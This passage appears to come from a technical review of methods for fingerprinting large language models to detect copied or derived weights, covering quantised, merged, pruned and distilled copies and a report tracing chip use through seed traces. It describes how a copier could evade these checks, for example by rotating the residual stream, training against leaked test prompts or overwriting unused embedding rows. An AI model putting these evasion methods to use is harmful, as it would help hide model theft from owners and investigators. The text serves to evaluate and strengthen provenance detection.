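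TrFP's scores near 1 are impressive, but models derived from Llama 2 may be unusually easy to match to it. Across seven newer model families, TrFP's average for related pairs was 0.887, even though many of those copies had far less further training than Llemma. A chat-tuned version of the pruned 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.9996 against the full Llama 2, although the pruned model itself scored only 0.910. Fine-tuning on chat data should not make a pruned model almost identical to the model before pruning, so the higher score is hard to believe and needs checking.

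AttnDiff, which compares shifts in attention, gave a score of at least 0.98 to every fine-tuned and pruned Llama 2 model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Those scores alone are weak evidence that a model derives from Llama 2, because AttnDiff also gives high scores to some independent models.

### Quantised and merged copies

Quantisation, usually to 4 or 8 bits, makes E a small, nearly random error. TrFP scored 0.920 for a quantised copy of Falcon3-7B, 0.892 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.829 for Qwen3-1.7B, while AttnDiff scored 0.982 to 0.989 for the same three. HuRef's products scored above 0.97 for the Falcon and Qwen copies but only 0.007 for the OLMo copy. Rounding alone could not have lowered the score that far, because a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B kept a cosine of 0.998 in Bin Adil and Aamir's measurements. A quantised file packs several weights into each stored number, so the low score may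 come from a program that unpacked them in the wrong order, which would make any copy look unrelated.

Merging adds weights from other models, but the result can still closely resemble the original. People mostly merge models with a common ancestor, because averaging unrelated weights usually produces a model that doesn't work. EvoLLM-JP-7B, for example, combines three models descended from Mistral 7B. Its TrFP similarities to them were 0.800, 0.806 and 0.810, and its plain weight cosine with each was above 0.99.

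Tang and colleagues count these as three correctly identified sources. The scores show that EvoLLM-JP belongs to the Mistral family, but they are weak evidence about its specific sources, since other models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B might score as high. To identify the sources, an investigator would have to subtract Mistral's weights from each model and compare the differences.

### Models with added layers

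A developer can also enlarge a model, as Upstage did when it made SOLAR-10.7B by expanding Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. Liu and colleagues call such reuse "weight repackaging" and tested it with FNF, which looks for groups of coordinates that are active together.

| Pair | Weights reused? | FNF | CKA of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and SOLAR-10.7B | Yes | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral-11B, a similar expansion | Yes | 0.582 | 0.992 |
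| SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B | Common ancestor | 0.796 | 0.332 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, chat versions | Not documented | 0.575 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, chat versions | Not documented | 0.537 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version, and Llama 3 8B | No | 0.377 | 0.794 |

FNF scores both enlarged models above its threshold of 0.5, while CKA fails to detect SOLAR. But SOLAR's score is no higher than the score between two generations of Qwen. A score of 0.57 therefore cannot show whether one model contains the other's weights or the same company trained both by similar methods. SOLAR's score is easier to distinguish from the scores between models from different companies.

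Comparing the matrices themselves gives a much more precise answer, as Zhang and Goldstein's reconstruction of SOLAR's layers showed. Adding layers barely changes the old matrices, so E is small in each of them and the investigator's main task is to find the right pairs. Comparing activations is harder, because every added layer changes the input to all later layers.

FNF also worked when Liu and colleagues removed half the parameters of two Llama 2 derivatives by four pruning methods. The eight scores ranged from 0.501, almost exactly at the threshold, to 0.969. For one of the pruned models, CKA fell to 0.001, close to the value for random data. Liu and colleagues note that pruning this severe can damage the model itself.

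### Training aimed at the fingerprint

Developers usually fine-tune or prune a model for reasons other than hiding its origin. But a copier who knows how a fingerprint works can train the copy to lower its fingerprint score. When HuRef tried this on the weight cosine, Llama's benchmark results collapsed while the cosine was still above 0.87. For fingerprints based on activations, the score also depends on the prompts that the investigator uses.

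Tang and colleagues tested TrFP against an opponent who knew the whole method but not the owner's prompts. They trained copies of Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to look different from the originals on the opponent's own 200 prompts, then measured their similarity to the originals on 200 different prompts.

On the opponent's prompts, the similarity fell towards −1. Because TrFP compares each prompt with the average, a score of −1 means prompts that used to move the residual stream more than average now move it less than average. On the owner's prompts, the similarity stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout. Putting more weight on evasion lowered this similarity only slightly further and increasingly damaged the models' performance. For Falcon3-7B, the strongest attack achieved almost no additional evasion and substantially reduced the model's capability.

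Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test of AttnDiff with a Japanese model derived from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their opponent had seen between 20 and 80 per cent of a set of 60 prompt pairs. They measured the similarity on the leaked pairs, on the rest of that set and on 60 fresh pairs:

| Share of the pairs leaked | Leaked pairs | Rest of the set | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
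| 40% | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| 80% | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

Before the attack, the similarity was 0.992, and the attack barely changed it on fresh pairs. The biggest drop came when the fewest pairs had leaked. Every run used the same amount of training, so each pair in a smaller leaked set was repeated more often, and the model apparently learned those particular prompts without changing how it handles others.

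The attacked models got better at predicting text, since their training also included ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 27.7 to between 22.0 and 23.7. The same amount of ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to about 19.8, so the copier gave up part of the possible improvement to evade detection.

Both results favour the investigator, but the opponents were weak. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack for 96 training steps on one pair of models, and it reduced the shifts in attention without directly targeting the similarity score. Tang and colleagues' opponent practised on one set of questions about common misconceptions, while the owner's prompts came from a collection of statements about social groups. An opponent with a broader range of prompts might do better. That collection is also the public dataset that Tang and colleagues use by default, so an opponent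 can guess the prompts of any owner who follows their published settings.

If the prompts are kept private, outsiders can't check an accusation based on them, and an owner free to pick them afterwards could search for ones that make an unrelated model look copied. To prevent this, the owner can publish a cryptographic commitment to the prompts in advance, as HuRef's owners do with their weights, and reveal them in the dispute. The prompts are then no longer secret, but replacing them is quick, because AttnDiff needs about five minutes on one graphics card to process 60 new pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

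A fingerprint computed from the weights alone uses no prompts that the investigator could keep secret, so a copier can calculate the score just as easily. Such a method therefore has to rely on evasion damaging the model. Zeng and colleagues did not test AWM against training designed to evade it.

### Distillation into fresh weights

A student distilled into fresh random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. The equation for a copy then has no LAR term, only E, so a better alignment or a more sensitive statistic would not help a weight fingerprint find a match.

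The student's starting weights matter when interpreting reports that a fingerprint "survives distillation". Zhang and colleagues report AttnDiff similarities between 0.987 and 0.9998 for four distilled models. But the cosine similarity between each student's weights and those of the model it was compared with was also at least 0.987, so every student had largely kept that model's weights. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is Qwen2.5-14B after training on text from DeepSeek-R1. AttnDiff correctly linked it to its parent, Qwen, but the test didn't compare it with its teacher, R1.

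FuseLLM-7B, which began as Llama 2 and was trained to imitate OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B, looks like a better example. Zhang and colleagues report similarities of 0.996 with Llama 2, 0.795 with OpenLLaMA and 0.785 with MPT-7B, and treat all three as sources. But elsewhere they report a similarity of only 0.219 between Llama 2 and MPT-7B, which is inconsistent with FuseLLM-7B being so similar to both.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two long lists of numbers. The similarity of 0.996 between FuseLLM and Llama 2 corresponds to an angle of about 5 degrees, and the 0.219 between Llama 2 and MPT-7B to about 77 degrees. The angle between FuseLLM and MPT-7B must then be at least 72 degrees, so their similarity can be at most about 0.30. The reported 0.785 for that pair can't have come from the same prompts and settings as the other two figures, so it is poor evidence that AttnDiff detects a teacher.

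Some cases fall between plain descent and distillation into fresh weights. Llama 3.2 1B inherited pruned weights and also learned from a larger model's outputs, and AWM could still detect the inheritance, but only barely. In another case, Zhu and colleagues retrained single layers from random weights, and double matching still recognised those layers.

In cases of full distillation, an investigator can compare only the behaviour of the teacher and the student. The teacher's owner may have better evidence in its records, such as a customer's requests for an enormous number of answers shortly before the student appeared.

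### What evasion costs

The methods of evasion require very different amounts of computation. Rotating the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 coordinates takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per weight, or 6 × 10¹³ in total, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and distillation takes about eight, including the teacher's share. Distilling a student of the same size on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, almost 2 billion times as many as the rotation.

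| What the copier does to a 7-billion-parameter model | Operations | Effect on capability | What can still reveal the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the stream and shuffles the hidden units | About 10¹⁴ | None | Double matching; in theory, TrFP |
| Trains on another 5.5 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10²³ | Can improve it | AWM |
| Prunes heavily | Little, unless retraining follows | A loss, which retraining partly repairs | AWM, TrFP |
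| Trains against known test prompts | Little | From a smaller improvement to a substantial loss | The same test with private prompts |
| Distils into fresh weights | 1.1 × 10²³ for 2 trillion tokens | The student may fall short of the teacher | Behaviour and records |

A copier who pays for distillation at this scale loses most of the savings from copying, although the teacher's outputs may still spare them much of the work of collecting good data. A smaller student trained on fewer tokens is cheaper to produce but usually less capable.

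Rewriting the weights takes almost no compute, so a careful copier has good reason to combine it with as many other changes as the budget allows. Few experiments test such combinations. Double matching succeeded on rewritten copies that had only light fine-tuning, and AWM recognised copies after trillions of tokens of further training, but their residual coordinates had not been changed. It is unknown how well any of these methods would work on a copy with both a rotated residual stream and several trillion tokens of further training.

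## Traces of the random starting weights

The random numbers that fill a model's weight matrices before training can leave a faint trace in the trained weights. An investigator who can reproduce those numbers can look for the trace without a second model for comparison.

### Reproducing a random draw

The starting weights come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns one value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed and settings always give the same sequence, so anyone who finds the seed and settings can regenerate the starting weights.

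Write a finished matrix as

W = aW⁰ + C,

where W⁰ holds the starting values, a is the share of them that remains, and C is what training has added. For unrelated lists of n numbers, the cosine similarity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cosine of ρ between W and W⁰ therefore lies ρ√n standard deviations, or "sigma", above chance. A gate matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has almost 59 million entries, so a cosine of only 0.01 would be 77 sigma.

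This test has a more reliable baseline than most fingerprints do. Numbers regenerated from a wrong seed are unrelated to the model's weights, however training has shaped them, so an investigator can produce any number of controls by trying other seeds.

### How the chip affects the draw

Will DePue used such a search to infer which chips Chinese developers had used, and reported the results on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The technique relies on how graphics chips fill a matrix, which Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. The chip splits the work among many parallel threads. The seed gives each thread its own list of numbers, and the threads take turns filling the matrix.

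Suppose thread A's list is 4, 7, 1, thread B's is 2, 9, 5 and thread C's is 8, 3, 6. Threads A and B alone would set six weights to 4, 2, 7, 9, 1, 5, while all three threads would set them to 4, 2, 8, 7, 9, 3. Only the first two weights agree, even though the seed is the same.

For a large matrix, PyTorch, a common programming library for machine learning, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), its processor cores. The thread count therefore narrows down the chip:

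| NVIDIA chips | Generation | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

Some weights, such as the embedding rows of words that never appeared in training, keep their starting values almost exactly. Most others keep only what the report calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. Unemployment Labs tried many seeds and thread counts, chose the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, and tested it on weights not used in the search.

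### The Blackwell readings

Six models from four companies matched a Blackwell layout, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence.

| Developer | Last model that fully matched Hopper | Models that matched Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (148 SMs) and V4-Pro (152), April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (152), July 2026; K3.1-Pro (152), November 2026 |
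| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (148), June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (152), October 2026 |

Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, came out six weeks before K3. It has Hopper-era weights plus a small part that matches the 148-SM layout, so the method can apparently detect parts that a developer added later.

The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, and DePue expected the best match arising by chance to reach about 8 sigma. If the scores of wrong combinations follow a bell curve, the probability that any of them exceeds 8 sigma is about 0.4 per cent. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the scores of the six models, because the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma and the weakest individual test reached 20 sigma.

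To check the step from thread count to chip, Unemployment Labs confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips. The method also agreed with developers' public statements for all 24 models whose hardware was known, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched the 152-SM layout. Agreement on all 24 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on a different type of chip, showed no NVIDIA pattern.

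AMD's MI300X chip, which the US also restricts, is the only alternative that DePue identified. It produces the same layouts when configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. NVIDIA's and AMD's chips give slightly different results for one calculation, so Unemployment Labs checked 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which the results differ. According to Owen, 363 matched NVIDIA's result and none matched AMD's. This test could not determine which manufacturer's chips were used for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a developer would have had to configure an entire cluster in an unusual way.

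### What a match leaves open

A match identifies the chip that generated the starting weights, but a developer can generate them on one machine and train on another. The report's summary therefore says the finding supports Blackwell training but does not prove it, though its list of findings calls the six models "Blackwell-trained". Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* treats the result as strong evidence of Blackwell training. Owen notes that TechCrunch also reported that the developers trained the models on the restricted chips.

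DePue estimates that each training run used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. These figures assume that the same chips generated the random starting weights and trained them. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. However, Owen reports that DePue has little confidence in the estimates.

The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law, since a Chinese company can rent Blackwell systems abroad. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, writes that the US government had already alleged that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The new report adds technical evidence that Moonshot had access to the chips, but this evidence can't show whether Moonshot bought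 or rented them.

A recovered seed can also be evidence that one model was trained from another. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. But a shared seed doesn't prove this, because a developer can start two separate runs from one seed. Programmers also tend to reuse a few favourite seeds, such as 42, so two companies with the same seed, software, matrix shapes and thread count could start from identical weights without copying anything. Their models would not be statistically independent, and a position-by-position test might link them.

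### Hiding the draw

The algebra implies that rewriting the weights can break the match this method relies on. Reordering the hidden units moves the rows of G and U and the columns of D, so those matrices would no longer match the regenerated sequence position by position, though the embedding still would. Rotating the residual stream would change every number in the embedding and break that match too.

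An investigator could still use the embedding rows of unused tokens. Rotating or reordering the stream preserves the dot products between rows, so the investigator could compare these products with those from a draw regenerated from a candidate seed. With 100 unused tokens, there are 4,950 products to compare, and the right seed would score about 70 standard deviations above chance if the rows had barely changed since the draw. A developer could prevent this by overwriting the unused rows, which would affect the outputs only for tokens that hardly ever occur.

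Before DeepSeek released a new model, a senior US official predicted that the company would remove technical indicators of its use of American chips, Deccan Herald reported. Whether or not DeepSeek removed any, the V4 models kept enough of their original order for the search to work. Now that the method is public, a developer could avoid detection even more simply by drawing the starting weights on a Hopper chip and training on Blackwell, so future Hopper readings will be weak evidence that a developer did not use Blackwell.

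### What an untrained model prefers

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for traces of the starting weights in a model's behaviour. They fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained Llama-style model, and about 20 per cent of the vocabulary accounted for 80 per cent of its next-token predictions. Changing the random seed changed which tokens the model predicted most often.

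Most of the same researchers explain the effect in a later paper, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), *Transformers Are Born Biased*. Suppose two unrelated inputs give a hidden unit the values a and b, both drawn from a standard bell curve. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the average of each becomes 1/√(2π) and the average of their product becomes 1/(2π). The average square is 1/2. The expected cosine between the two hidden vectors is therefore

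(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32,

although the inputs have nothing in common. Attention then averages over T tokens, which cancels much of what differs and keeps what they share, raising the cosine to

T / (T + π − 1),

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. All inputs end up pointing in a similar direction, which depends on the random weights, and the tokens whose output rows lie closest to it become the favourites.

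This derivation applies to a plain MLP. A gated MLP also multiplies by Ux, which is negative as often as positive before training, so the shared direction should largely disappear. That may explain why the effect was much weaker in a Llama-type model in one of Li and colleagues' comparisons. An untrained GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for up to 10.2 per cent of sequences, while the small Llama-type model never exceeded 0.09 per cent.

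### Finding the preferences after training

Training changes these preferences almost beyond recognition. The rank correlation between a token's probabilities before and after training was only about 0.006, so Tong and colleagues combine many such correlations:

1. Feed the same sequences of random vectors to two models, in place of token embeddings.
2. In each model, find the output coordinates with the lowest average values, and keep those that appear on both lists. (Li and colleagues use the highest instead.)
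3. For each remaining coordinate, compute the Kendall correlation between the two models across the inputs. This is the share of input pairs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.
4. Test whether these correlations are higher than those from two matrices of random numbers, and call the models related if the p-value is below 0.01.

The outputs can be token scores or the coordinates of the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes those scores. Unlike the chip search, this test needs two models, but one can be an untrained model that the investigator regenerates from a seed.

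Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. With the final hidden state, their t-tests gave these p-values:

| Untrained model compared with | Llama-style | Qwen-style |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained from it, four pairs | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0006 | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A model trained from another seed, four pairs | 0.035 to 0.426 | 0.026 to 0.286 |

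The test classified all 16 pairs correctly. But three of the eight p-values for different seeds are below 0.05, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if the pairs were independent trials. The random matrices may be too simple a baseline, because their columns are independent and a real model's coordinates are not.

The signal also fades with further training. When compared with Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 1.5 had a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶, but Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens, had a p-value of 0.002. An investigator who checked 37 possible parents would get at least one value that low by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues' double matching gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for Code Llama and Llama 2 7B.

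### Whether other fingerprints appear too late

Tong et al. (2026), in the conference version of *SeedPrints*, argue that existing fingerprints are unreliable during pretraining because they depend on patterns that emerge only after substantial training. The 2025 version gives an example. Two small Llama-style models, trained from different seeds, each received further training on children's stories or on code. The table compares the resulting models with the first of the two:

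| Further training | Same starting model? | Standard deviations | REEF | Cosine of weights | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Yes | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Stories | No | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| Code | Yes | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.585 | 0.123 |
| Code | No | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.301 | 0.026 |

The criticism is justified for the standard deviations and for REEF, which mainly reflect the effects of training. An independent model scored 0.950 on the standard deviations, higher than the 0.927 used to accuse Huawei. The models were small and shared an architecture and training recipe, but the result shows that the statistic can be this high without copying.

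Whether the other two methods fail depends on the threshold. Tong and colleagues required a similarity of 0.8, so they counted 0.585 and 0.123 as failures, but both scores are well above those of the independent model. HuRef also gave about 0.19 between each untrained model and its trained version. With a threshold based on unrelated models, the methods might well have identified these pairs as related. The comparison did not include Zhu and colleagues' permutation test, which is valid at any stage of training and had already distinguished two OLMo models with different seeds.

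For finished models, SeedPrints has no clear advantage. On 58 models from LeafBench, its AUC was 0.992, compared with 0.995 for the standard deviations and 0.994 for HuRef.

### Rewriting and SeedPrints

A model's tendency to favour certain tokens is part of its outputs, so no transformation that preserves outputs can remove it. The published test is more fragile because it bypasses the embedding and feeds random vectors directly into the model. If a copier rotates the residual stream by R, giving the copy a vector x has the same effect as giving the original a different vector, Rᵀx. On average, the copy would still favour the same tokens, since a rotated random vector is just as random, but the two models' outputs for individual inputs should no longer be correlated. If the test uses the final hidden state, its coordinates would no longer match between the models either.

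This is an inference, because Tong and colleagues tested fine-tuned, merged and quantised models, but none with a reordered or rotated stream. Feeding in random tokens and reading the token scores would fix the problem for models with the same vocabulary, but it would probably weaken the signal. When the Llama-style test used token scores, the p-values for untrained models and their trained versions were only as low as 0.002 to 0.006.

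Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that generated text can also distinguish models that differ only in their random seed. Changes to the weights that leave outputs the same would not affect this evidence. But small initial differences can grow during training into differences in the text a model generates, so that text can be recognisable even if no trace of the starting weights survives.
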